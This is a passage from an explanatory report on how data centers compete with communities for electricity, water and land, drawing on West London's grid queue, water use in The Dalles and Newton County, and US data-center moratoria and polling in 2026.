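In 2024 SSEN also looked for capacity that customers had reserved but were not ready to use. Some customers had expected more tenants than they got, and others had dropped planned investments. SSEN found enough to offer capacity or earlier connection dates to all 34 stalled developers on the authority's list.

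The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025) reports that 16,944 homes have been "unlocked" since summer 2022, including 11,690 with the authority's support. The authority knew of only one development that had planning permission, was ready to proceed and still lacked the power it needed.

These figures count homes promised a connection, built or not. They cover only developments the authority knew about, and the larger total may include some that never faced a long delay. They also don't show how many developers gave up. The harm was a delay to thousands of homes in a city short of housing. Shelter is a necessity, so the delay comes closer to deprivation than PJM's higher bills do for most households. However, nobody already living in the area lost power because of the queue.

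A London Assembly committee later investigated and concluded that a lack of grid capacity had temporarily halted new housing in parts of the three boroughs, and that this could happen again without long-term planning (*Data Centres delay housing delivery*, 2025). It wants planning law to treat data centers as a separate category of building, so that planners can take their power needs into account.

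In August, Koopman (2026) reported in *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved* that Hounslow's councillors had backed a data center needing an 80 MVA connection. That is nearly eight times the combined capacity of all the staged connections in March 2024. Across London, developers have requested about ten times the capacity that existing data centers use.

### Readiness tests and deposits

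Ofgem has proposed two measures against speculative data centers. One would require developers to show, at set milestones, that they have a credible customer, funding, and orders for equipment with long delivery times. Developers who failed to show this could lose their place in the queue for a grid connection.

The other is a deposit for data centers above 40 MW. Developers would put up security of between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW when they accepted an offer, get it back when they connected, and forfeit it if they dropped out. For an 80 MW project, that is £19 million to £57 million. A company holding ten places in the hope of selling one would risk a deposit on each.

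Most respondents to an earlier consultation supported a deposit, but more of them favored versions that would return the money in stages or start small and grow than a fixed sum. Ofgem preferred a fixed sum because it is simpler and discourages speculation from the start. It could also deter smaller developers with sound projects but little cash. Some developers might request 39 MW to stay below the 40 MW threshold. The later consultation closed in September, and the deposit was still only a proposal in late November.

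Neither measure adds capacity or gives homes priority. In the worked example, they would help the 5,000 waiting homes only if the data center dropped out and no other data center was next in line. During a wider reform of British connections, which also covers power plants, the queue fell from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, mostly because developers opted out of firm offers. Even so, 210 of the 340 projects with protected connection dates faced a change of date or connection point, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

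### Choosing who goes first

A regulator could also give housing priority outright. In the example, all 10,000 homes would connect and the data center would wait for its last 10 MW. West London's staged connections had a similar effect without singling out housing, because they favored anyone who needed little power at a time. SSEN had previously been willing to let small projects pass larger ones only if this did not delay the larger ones or raise their costs.

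Housing developers could also wait longer than under first come, first served if officials gave some data centers priority. In March 2026 the British government consulted on using new powers to identify strategically important electricity users, and it already regards AI as a strategic opportunity.

### Connections that can be cut at peak

In this example, the grid is short by only 10 MW, and only at times of peak demand. If the data center agreed to give up a ninth of its power in those hours, or to run that part of its equipment on batteries, everyone could connect immediately. This would be cheaper than building a new substation. Engineers call it an interruptible or "non-firm" connection. It suits some computing work better than homes, because that work can wait a few hours.

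SSEN tried a related approach in 2024, offering to pay existing customers to use less electricity or generate more at busy times. It sought 81 MW this way in May and 160 MW in August, and got less both times. Providers said the area had too few suitable batteries, generators and flexible users.

In July 2026, PJM proposed a similar plan on a much larger scale, often called "connect and manage". Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) explains that new data centers could join the grid without bringing new power plants, provided they were the first to be cut off when supply ran short. Data centers would be connected sooner, and households would be less likely to lose power because of them.

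In June, FERC told grid operators to fix their rules for data centers, but in October it rejected most of PJM's plan. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), the commission found that cutting off large users without matching new generation intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. These objections concern who made the rule and how it treated different customers, not whether interruptible connections would work technically. States could still require interruptible connections, or data centers could accept them by contract.

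In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could shorten the wait for a connection and show sooner where supply will fall short, but it would not by itself settle who loses power in a shortage.

### Energy, wires or rules?

West London was not short of energy. Some developers there asked the neighboring network, which draws on the same national supply, for a connection and got much earlier connection dates. The drawback was the cost of laying cables across the boundary.

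Grid capacity was a real limit in some places. In the winter of 2021–22, demand peaked at 118 percent of rated capacity at the Southfield Road substation, but at only 70 percent at Northolt. National Grid does not expect to finish the transmission upgrade until 2037.

Even so, the queue's rules seem to have caused most of the delay to housing. Nearly all the stalled homes the authority knew of had a connection offer by early 2025, before any major upgrade. Homes and data centers still needed the same cables, so their inputs overlapped as much as in 2022. The difference was that SSEN and National Grid had stopped making small projects wait for upgrades that mainly large projects needed, and had reassigned capacity that others were not using.

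Better rules could help less in PJM, where power plants are also scarce. In west London, they may not be enough for long, since some of the capacity now serving homes was available only because other customers had reserved it but not yet used it. If data centers use all their reserved capacity before 2037, housing developers could face long waits again.

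## Water in The Dalles, Oregon, and Newton County, Georgia

Water supply is usually more local than electricity supply. A grid can bring power from hundreds of miles away, but a city depends on the rivers, reservoirs and wells its pipes reach. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers now use nearly 40 percent of the city's water. In Newton County, Georgia, people who live beside a Meta data center say its construction ruined their wells.

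### How cooling uses water

In evaporative cooling, water carries heat from the servers to a tower, where fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest recirculates. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A site that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely this way would evaporate nearly a million gallons of water a day.

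In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates past the chips through sealed pipes, so very little escapes. The heat still has to leave the building. Dry cooling, in which fans blow outdoor air over dry pipes, needs almost no water, but an evaporative tower may need a lot. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which has closed-loop cooling and will still need 8 million gallons a day at full size.

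Saving water usually takes more electricity because dry cooling works poorly when the outdoor air is hot. According to Akinade and colleagues, evaporative cooling needs 25 to 35 percent less power than dry cooling at the summer peak. If a dry-cooled site needs 30 MW for cooling on a hot afternoon, evaporative cooling would cut that to about 21 MW, and the operator could use the other 9 MW to run more servers on the same grid connection. A data center that uses less of a town's water can therefore add to the grid's peak demand, which is already a problem in PJM.

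### Four ways to measure water use

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes in, and water consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. Homes consume only 5 to 15 percent of the water they withdraw because most of it goes back through the sewers, while data centers with evaporative cooling consume 70 to 90 percent. Two correct figures for the same site can therefore seem to conflict. According to The Blaze's *Google data center gobbled up nearly 300 million gallons of Oregon city's*, city records show that Google's data centers in The Dalles used 355 million gallons in 2021, but Google reported 274.5 million. The city was probably counting withdrawal, while Google was counting consumption.

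Peak-day demand is the most water a user takes in a single day. Most customers of a public water system use 1.5 to 2.5 times their daily average on their peak day, but data centers can use from 3 to more than 30 times theirs. In Wisconsin, Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day for a site that would average 23,000.

Many power plants evaporate water for cooling, so generating a data center's electricity also consumes water, often in a different river basin. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, consumed about 700,000 liters on site, and Akinade and colleagues put the total at 5.4 million liters when they include electricity. A site that switches to dry cooling can therefore move some of its water use to a power plant rather than eliminate it.

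### Google's growing share in The Dalles

The Dalles is a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River. Google opened its first data center there in 2006. The figures below come from city records, as reported by Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, Fortune (2026) and OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

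| Year | Google's water use (million gallons) | Share of city use |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | about 25% |
| 2024 | 434 | about 33% |
| 2025 | nearly 550 | nearly 40% |

Google's water use grew more than fivefold in 13 years, while the city's population grew by about 12 percent. The shares in the table imply that Google accounted for at least three-quarters of the growth in the city's total water use. Only part of Google's use is for AI, since the same buildings also run services such as Gmail, YouTube and Search.

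For years residents could not see these figures. In 2021 The Oregonian, the state's largest newspaper, asked the city how much water Google used. The city sued the newspaper to avoid disclosing the amount, which Google considered a trade secret. Selsky reported in *City OKs Google data centers amid secrecy, water worries* that the city council unanimously approved a deal for more data centers that November, while the figures were still confidential.

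The city dropped the lawsuit after 13 months, once Google decided that its water use was not a trade secret. Google agreed to pay $53,000 for the newspaper's legal costs and $106,000 for the city's. The records showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years (Rogoway 2022, *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*). The city still refused to publish how much water it had promised Google for the future (Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*). In March 2026 the mayor, Richard Mays, said the earlier secrecy was "coming back to haunt us".

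Under the 2021 deal, Google agreed to spend $28.5 million on wells, storage tanks and pumps that the city would own, and the city guaranteed it a certain amount of water each year. Google received large tax breaks in a closely related agreement. The water is therefore allocated by a contract between a company and a city, rather than by a market price or a treaty.

Google's money increased the water supply. A system completed in October 2025 stores rainy-season water underground for use in dry months. *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon* (Townsend, 2025), Google's announcement, puts the gain at more than 100 million gallons a year. Google's own water use rose by slightly more than that in 2025 alone.

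### The reservoir dispute

The city also wants to enlarge its reservoir from about 900 acre-feet to 3,000 (one acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The reservoir borders the Mount Hood National Forest, and a bill in Congress would transfer 150 acres of the forest to the city, which could then avoid a federal environmental review. The House passed the bill in December 2025, but it had not become law by late September 2026, according to *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab* (Hough, 2026), a post by an opponent of the bill.

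Environmental groups think Google is the real reason for the expansion. The city told federal regulators in 2020 that its reservoir would be large enough for at least another ten years. Google announced its new data centers the following year, and the city began planning for more water. Its 2024 water plan includes an unnamed industrial user that would need about a million gallons a day.

The city and Google both deny the connection. The city has planned a larger reservoir since 1991, and its former public works director says the unnamed user isn't Google. Google's demand still affects how soon the city needs the larger reservoir, though the plans may well be older than that demand. *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the magazine of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reports that the city expects nonresidential use to triple over 50 years and residential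 use to grow by 45 percent.

The Dalles also shows that a city beside a large river can still run short of water. Akinade and colleagues cite a calculation that a 250 MW data center there would put almost no stress on river flow, even in a drought. That is plausible for the Columbia, but the city gets about 80 percent of its water from Dog River, a small mountain stream that has sometimes run dry. Taking more from it could harm threatened salmon and steelhead downstream.

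The Dalles expects to spend about $260 million on its water system over 20 years. Google's taxes and other payments should cover almost a quarter, and loans and higher rates will cover the rest. The 2024 plan forecasts that residential rates will rise by 99 percent by 2036. Some of the work would be necessary even without Google, so the forecast does not show how much of the increase is due to data centers.

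### The wells beside Meta's data center

Meta began building its data center in Newton County, east of Atlanta, in 2018. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet away and get their water from a private well. Tan reports in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that the couple's appliances failed within months of the start of construction. Within a year the water pressure had dropped to a trickle, and soon afterward the kitchen and bathroom taps ran dry. Jeff Morris traced the problem to sediment. By 2025 the couple had spent $5,000 on it and could not afford a new well for $25,000.

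They now bring in about 50 gallons of water a month for drinking, cooking and cleaning. In 2026 they and three other families sued Meta and the local development authority. The families allege that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026).

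Meta denies this, saying that all the water for construction and operation came from a local utility and that a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties. The study warrants caution because Meta has an interest in the outcome. The evidence for the families' claim is also incomplete. One neighbor told WSB-TV (2026) that his well had become muddier but that he could not say Meta was responsible, while another said his water was fine. The development authority did not test the wells before construction, so there is no reliable record of their earlier condition.

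If the families are right, they lost their water because of blasting during construction, not because Meta used it. Blasting for a warehouse or a highway could have done the same damage. The case would then be evidence of harm from construction, with little bearing on whether computers and people need the same inputs.

### Newton County's supply and the 33 percent rate increase

Unlike with the wells, Meta does compete with other customers for water from the public system. The head of the county's water and sewerage authority told Tan that Meta used about 10 percent of the county's daily water. WSB-TV later reported 102,000 gallons a day, or 2 percent, without giving a source. Both shares are consistent with a county total of around 5 million gallons a day, so the disagreement is about how much Meta uses.

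Tan also reported that the county was on track for a water deficit by 2030. The forecast appears to come from Newton County and the City of Covington's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), which covers a system that also supplies neighboring counties. After an expansion, the system would have a permit for an average of 27 million gallons a day. In the worst case, demand in 2030 would exceed this by 0.6 million gallons a day if industry used as much recycled water as possible, or by 1.9 million if it used none. The lowest projection has no shortfall until 2045.

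Two Meta sites account for 1 million gallons a day of the worst-case demand in 2030. A development called Project Lighthouse accounts for 2.5 million, and a Rivian car factory and a Takeda drug plant together account for up to 2.2 million. Meta's sites could therefore turn a small surplus into a small deficit, but so could several other users.

New data centers could change this quickly. By mid-2025, nine more companies had applied to build in the county, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day. Akinade and colleagues report that the county could not accommodate one request of that size. Local officials can protect residents by refusing a new customer, if they do so before promising it water.

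Blair Northen, the mayor of Mansfield, a town in Newton County, told Tan in 2025 that water rates would rise 33 percent over two years, compared with a typical 2 percent a year. A $50 monthly bill would become $66.50 instead of about $52. Akinade and colleagues link the increase to the cost of new infrastructure, but neither they nor Tan estimates how much of it is due to the data centers. The county's planned $125 million treatment plant expansion would also serve new homes and factories.

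### National totals and one town's hottest day

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, or 47 million gallons a day. The US Geological Survey estimated that in 2015 the country withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation and about 27 billion for household use. Data centers' consumption was about 0.04 percent of the irrigation figure and 0.2 percent of the household figure. These percentages compare consumption by data centers with withdrawals for the other two uses, but using withdrawals for all three would not change them much.

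More recent projections are higher. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals by US public water systems by 2030. At the 2015 rate of about 39 billion gallons a day, that would be roughly 230 to 430 million gallons a day. Even the higher figure is less than 0.4 percent of the amount withdrawn for irrigation.

A data center that uses a tiny share of the nation's water can still overload a town's water system. Suppose a town's treatment plant can deliver 5 million gallons a day, and its residents and businesses use 2 million on an average day and 4 million on the hottest. A new data center averages 200,000 gallons a day, about 0.0005 percent of the water that US public systems supply. The town then needs 2.2 million gallons on an average day, less than half of what the plant can deliver.

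On the hottest day, the data center uses ten times as much water as it does on an average day, a ratio recorded in one Northern Virginia service area. That adds 2 million gallons to the town's 4 million, for a total 1 million more than the plant can supply. A full reservoir would not help, because the plant cannot treat and pump the water any faster. The town would have to restrict lawn watering, risk low pressure or make the data center use less. If the data center's use only doubled on the hottest day, as the town's does, total demand would be 4.4 million gallons and nobody would have to cut back.

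Akinade and colleagues measure this pressure by dividing the water a data center evaporates on its peak day by the most its local utility can deliver. If the data center in the example evaporated 80 percent of its water, the result would be 32 percent. Results at ten real US sites ranged from 0.2 to 134 percent.

### Is the water issue overblown?

People who consider data centers' water use a minor concern can point to much larger uses and losses. US water utilities lose about 6 billion gallons a day, mostly through leaks, which is well over 100 times data centers' average daily consumption in 2023. Even in cities with many data centers, they may account for little of the water demand. In Hillsboro, Oregon, their share was only 1.76 percent in 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026).

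Data centers also have alternatives to drinking water that people don't. They can use treated wastewater, as Amazon does at 24 locations, or dry cooling. Google switched a planned data center in Uruguay to air cooling after a severe drought and public protests. In California, one switch to dry cooling saved 3.4 million gallons a month and raised total costs by only 0.7 percent. At that price, a shortage of drinking water caused by cooling would be largely the result of poor planning.

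Akinade and colleagues argue that national comparisons don't capture the problem because utilities have to build for the peak day. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a data center asked for 1.2 million, and the request led to an upgrade costing more than $100 million. Lebanon, Indiana, will not be able to supply Meta's full 8 million gallons a day until 2031. Nationwide, data centers could need 700 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, costing $7 billion to $58 billion.

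They also object to comparisons with golf courses and beef. Public water systems supply less than a tenth of the water golf courses use and under 2 percent of the water used to produce animal products. Closing a golf course that has its own well would not let a town's treatment plant serve another customer. Fixing leaks helps only if the leaks are in the same system and the saved water is available on the days it is needed.

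Critics of the water panic are right that data centers aren't causing a national shortage, but they can strain local water systems, as Akinade and colleagues argue. For residents, the more useful questions are how much water the local system can deliver on its worst day and who will pay to expand it. Developers have paid for such work in Louisiana and in Leesburg, Virginia. Where they don't, households may face higher bills long before any shortage. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), a Colorado mayor gives water as one of the reasons for halting new data centers.

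### What companies have to report

Companies often publish water totals for large regions or their whole business, which do not show whether a particular town is under strain. Some release more detail. After the lawsuit ended, Google published *Data Center Water Profile* (2023), a report on its water use in The Dalles. Citizens' groups in states including South Carolina and Wisconsin have gone to court for basic figures.

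US rules on reporting data centers' water use vary by state. California and Texas require it, while Ahmed describes Oregon's requirements as virtually nonexistent. In Georgia, an environmental group found figures in the regional studies that developers must file when a very large site needs rezoning. In April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon asking about their water use and cooling methods (Wyden's office, *Wyden Demands Big Tech Execs Answer Questions About Data Centers’ Water Impact*, 2026).

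The European Union requires data centers to report water usage effectiveness, which is the liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. This measure can improve while the burden on a town gets worse. If a site doubles its computing from 100 million to 200 million kilowatt-hours and its water use rises from 100 million to 150 million liters, its score improves from 1.0 to 0.75, even though the town has to supply 50 percent more water. The score also doesn't distinguish drinking water from recycled water, and an annual average doesn't show how much water the site uses on its peak day.

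Published figures can also be wrong. In January 2026, Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) reported that residential water rates in The Dalles would rise by 7 percent by 2036. After the mayor called the story inaccurate, OPB checked it line by line. Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, explains that the correct forecast was 99 percent and that the city had not pointed out the error. On a $50 monthly bill, the increase would be $49.50 rather than $3.50.

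### Has a household lost its drinking water?

Nobody has shown that a household in The Dalles or Newton County lost its drinking water because a data center used it. The closest case is the Morrises, who have lost the normal use of their well. They blame construction rather than the data center's water use, and the cause is disputed.

Two other incidents in 2026 drew similar attention. In one, Skibell (2026) reported in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* that residents of Fayetteville, Georgia, had noticed low water pressure, and that a nearby data center campus had used nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying for it. The county now says one of its earlier letters was unclear and blames the billing problem on a change to smart meters (Atlanta Tribune (2026)). Low pressure is a nuisance and could become serious, but it is not the same as losing the supply.

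In Cheyenne, Wyoming, officials traced a rare bacterium in the city's recycled water to a contractor building a Meta data center. The city used that water only for irrigation, and the bacterium did not reach the drinking supply. A Meta spokesperson said that the project's general contractor, a different company, had its own water tested and that the tests did not find the bacterium (Rogelberg, 2026, *Wyoming officials say Meta’s 715,000-square-foot data center is responsible for contaminating its*).

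Damage to private wells could easily go unproven. The US Environmental Protection Agency says that neither it nor the state of Georgia regulates these wells, so owners may have no official record of what their water was like before a problem began. Independent tests of nearby wells before and during construction would cost little compared with a billion-dollar data center and would make disputes like the one in Newton County much easier to settle.

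## Local bans on data centers in 2026

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most US states had moved to pause new data centers, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). They usually do this with a moratorium, a temporary official halt to approving or building a kind of project. Data centers use the same electricity, water and land as the residents who object to them, so these pauses are the most direct test of whether input overlap predicts political conflict. There is plainly conflict, but it is harder to tell whether it is worse where data centers put more strain on what people need.

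### Statewide pauses in New York and Texas

New York acted first, with an executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in July 2026. The order pauses permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, for one year, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Some legislators think this is too weak, and on December 2 they held a rally for a stricter bill that was then on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

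Texas paused grid connections for data centers but did not ban building them. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data center waiting to join the state's main grid before letting any of them proceed. The grid's operator, ERCOT, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and data centers accounted for around 90 percent of the new requests. As in Britain's connection queue, many of these projects will probably never be built.

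The order, set out in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), requires developers to disclose information that bears almost directly on input overlap. They must say how much of their power they will supply themselves and how much they will draw from the grid, and whether they will bring or reuse their own water or take water that local communities need. They must also disclose their owners, any tax breaks, and their plans to limit noise and traffic. Developers who fail to comply will be denied a grid connection.

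ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals. The governor's order changed the timetable and added requirements, and the audit now covers up to 300 projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT expected to finish by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-center permits by mid-November (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

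Maine nearly enacted the first statewide ban. Its legislature approved an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data center planned at a closed paper mill in Jay. The town had struggled to find another use for the site and had already approved the project.

### Boise's moratorium

On November 6, 2026, Mayor Lauren McLean of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" within the city. The city council held a hearing on November 10 and approved the moratorium, and it took effect immediately. Boise had no applications for such a data center, so the city described the moratorium as preventive. McLean said she was "pulling the emergency brake" because Idaho had no statewide moratorium.

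Boise's council acted before any mega data center was using the city's water or power, and before any developer had formally asked to. Overlap was still relevant, because the city's stated reasons included the electricity, water and land that a large facility would need. The city also cited noise, heat and emissions, which harm neighbors without competing with them for inputs. The council was responding to expected overlap, and people can expect overlap even in places where it would cause little trouble.

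Other local governments have paused data centers for similar reasons, though support has varied. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause to June 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. The board of Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a year-long pause in April in response to residents' worries about energy and water, according to *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026).

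### State law and the map of moratoria

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) collected moratoria from 222 communities in 30 states up to April 2026. Most concern data centers, and the rest cover solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Of the 213 measures with a known date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Michigan had 34 communities with data-center moratoria and Georgia had at least 24. These state counts are a poor guide to public opinion, because states differ in what they let local governments do.

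Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoria. Virginia's supreme court established this for the state in 1975, when it struck down Fairfax County's freeze on development plans. Loudoun County, the largest data-center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium and instead began requiring special approval for each data center. Its board nevertheless voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, DCD reported, a step that could face a legal challenge. Pennsylvania's local governments cannot impose a moratorium, although a July Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of the state's voters opposed an AI data center in their community.

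*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had a ban by May 2026 and only one Texas county did. Texas counties have very little power over zoning, which probably explains much of the gap. Using the number of moratoria to measure conflict would therefore wrongly suggest that Texans didn't mind data centers.

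Most moratoria are also milder than a permanent ban. Aton describes them as mostly pauses while officials write development standards. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August and was still arguing over its new zoning rules in November.

### The ballot measures

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and in 46 they favored tighter controls, either by approving a new restriction or by rejecting a proposal that would have helped data centers, as Ballotpedia (2026) explained when the first four results came in.

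Opponents won 46 of 47 local votes, which is strong evidence that they win when the question reaches the ballot. The results are weaker evidence of opinion across the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organized, and a town that welcomes its data center has little reason to hold a vote. The results also don't show why people voted as they did. Some may have feared that their wells would run dry, while others may have disliked AI or distrusted the council.

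### How trackers count cancelled projects

Estimates of how many projects local opposition has stopped vary widely because they measure different things. The table draws on Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026); Koyama, Chen and Saxena's *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026); Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*; and the count by Clark and colleagues.

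| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Value of blocked or delayed projects | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Delayed or cancelled projects | At least 75, worth over $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled projects | At least 25 |
| Clark and colleagues | 2021 to May 2026 | Cancelled projects | At least 88 |

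Data Center Watch, a research firm, includes delayed projects in its dollar total, so a $10 billion campus that opens six months late can add as much as one that never opens. Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news outlet, found only 25 cancellations in 2025, although nearly 100 projects met opposition. Dollar totals also depend on developers' announced plans, which may have been unrealistic. If a company cancels a data center in one county and builds it in the next, the total still includes the full value of the cancelled project.

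The cause of a cancellation can be unclear too. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data center on about 190 acres. The company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction, but residents had also protested and petitioned over water, air quality and costs. Data Center Watch itself notes that regulation and an aging grid delay projects.

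Its count of opposition groups avoids some of these problems. The number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, across 49 states. In some places people organized in response to rumors of a data center, before any developer had filed plans.

Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, expect most of the effect to fall on smaller developers. They doubt that any of this slows the largest companies much, since those companies can expand existing campuses and worry more about grid connections. But the paper was written in February, before most of the year's moratoria and ballot measures.

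### How much land data centers take

Land is a fully rival input, since land under a data center can't also be used for crops or homes. Nationally, though, data centers take up very little of it. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) analyzes 4,147 US data-center locations. If each covered 190 acres, like the planned Wake County campus, together they would cover about 790,000 acres. That equals 0.09 percent of the roughly 880 million acres of farmland the Department of Agriculture counted in 2022. Most existing data centers are far smaller than 190 acres, but the estimate leaves out the power plants and transmission lines that serve them.

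American farmland shrank by about 20 million acres between 2017 and 2022, roughly 25 times a generous estimate of all the land data centers occupy. Doubling the number of data centers would not come close to threatening the national food supply.

Competition with housing is more local. A 190-acre site could hold 760 homes at four per acre, which would matter in a crowded suburb but hardly at all in a county with plenty of empty land. Some data centers are also built on sites that nobody else wants. A developer is turning the former Sears headquarters in Illinois into a 200-megawatt campus, and others are reusing idle aluminum smelters in Kentucky and Maryland.

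Even so, people dislike giving land to data centers. Data centers were the least popular form of development in a poll published in August 2026 by ITIF, a think tank that favors building them (*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*). If scarcity of land were the main objection, people should dislike other large developments about as much.

### The Digital Gateway

The best-known land dispute is in Prince William County, Virginia, next to Loudoun. Rural landowners there asked the county to open about 2,100 acres to data centers so they could sell their land for far more than it would bring as farmland or country homes. Two developers, QTS and Compass, planned as many as 37 data centers on the land, which they called the Digital Gateway. The land borders Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles.

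Neighbors and preservation groups objected to the noise, the power lines and the effect on the battlefield. They also feared that runoff would pollute a reservoir that supplies drinking water. The chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost her party's primary in June 2023 to a candidate who opposed it. That December, weeks before the new board took office, the outgoing board approved the rezoning 4 to 3 after a hearing that lasted more than a day.

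Residents of a nearby housing development sued. In August 2025 a circuit court judge declared the rezoning void because the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearing. The developers appealed.

The ruling was based on newspaper notices and access to documents, so it did not decide whether data centers were a good use of the land. Few homes could have been built on most of the site anyway, because the county had long allowed only one for every ten acres there, or around 210 on 2,100 acres. The landowners and the companies that wanted the land agreed on a price, and the conflict was between them and the people who would live beside the data centers.

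### House prices near data centers

Data centers' effects on neighbors should influence house prices, but the evidence is mixed. Akinade and colleagues mention emerging evidence that data centers may reduce nearby property values.

Ma reviews research finding that data centers raise local house prices, wages and the number of businesses. Prices can still fall near a data center, because tax revenue and jobs benefit a whole county while noise and ugly views affect the nearest streets. If a data center raised prices by 1 percent across a county but lowered them by 3 percent on the nearest streets, the average homeowner would gain, while the owner of a $700,000 house next door would lose $21,000 and have the strongest reason to attend a hearing.

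### How fast opinion changed

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Sixty-one percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Opposition was highest among Democrats, at 69 percent, but more than half of Republicans and independents were also opposed.

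Views of AI barely moved in those four months. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. The share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed at about two-thirds. People who used AI often were more hopeful about it, but 60 percent of them opposed local data centers, compared with 64 percent of people who never used it.

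A growing dislike of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition. Data centers themselves must have changed, or at least what people heard about them.

Rising electricity bills are one possible reason for the bans. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* describes a poll of 4,118 registered voters in May 2026. More than half blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices, up from 28 percent the previous August. Over the same nine months, the share who would oppose a data center near their home rose from four in ten to seven in ten.

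Blame and opposition rising together does not prove that blame caused the opposition, since people who turn against data centers for other reasons may then blame them for high bills. The regional pattern of blame also fits poorly with prices. Data centers have raised capacity costs on PJM's grid, but Watten and colleagues found no sign that they had raised average rates nationally up to 2024. Heatmap's respondents gave similar answers across the country, and data centers were the most commonly blamed cause in every region except the West, where the oil and gas industry led by one percentage point. People seem to be reacting to national news about bills as well as to their own bills.

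### The reasons people give

Opponents of local data centers most often cite resources as their reason. Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults in March 2026, and 50 percent of those who opposed a local data center mentioned its effect on local resources (The Washington Times, 2026). Quality of life came up in 22 percent of opponents' answers and the cost of living in 20 percent, while only 14 percent expressed a generally negative view of AI.

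The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults, got similar answers in June. When people explained their views in their own words, "water," "resources" and "environment" were among the words opponents used most. In the Caltech survey by Clark and colleagues, 45 percent of 2,187 respondents chose electricity use as their main environmental concern and 27 percent chose water use. That question covered only the environment, so the answers don't show how much either concern matters compared with, for example, distrust of technology companies.

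The largest collection of unprompted opinion comes from the discussion site Reddit. Koyama and colleagues gathered 798 posts about data centers, with more than 102,000 comments, and used a language model to sort the posts into those for, against and neutral. They found 243 posts against and 96 in favor. A second program grouped the opposing posts by theme:
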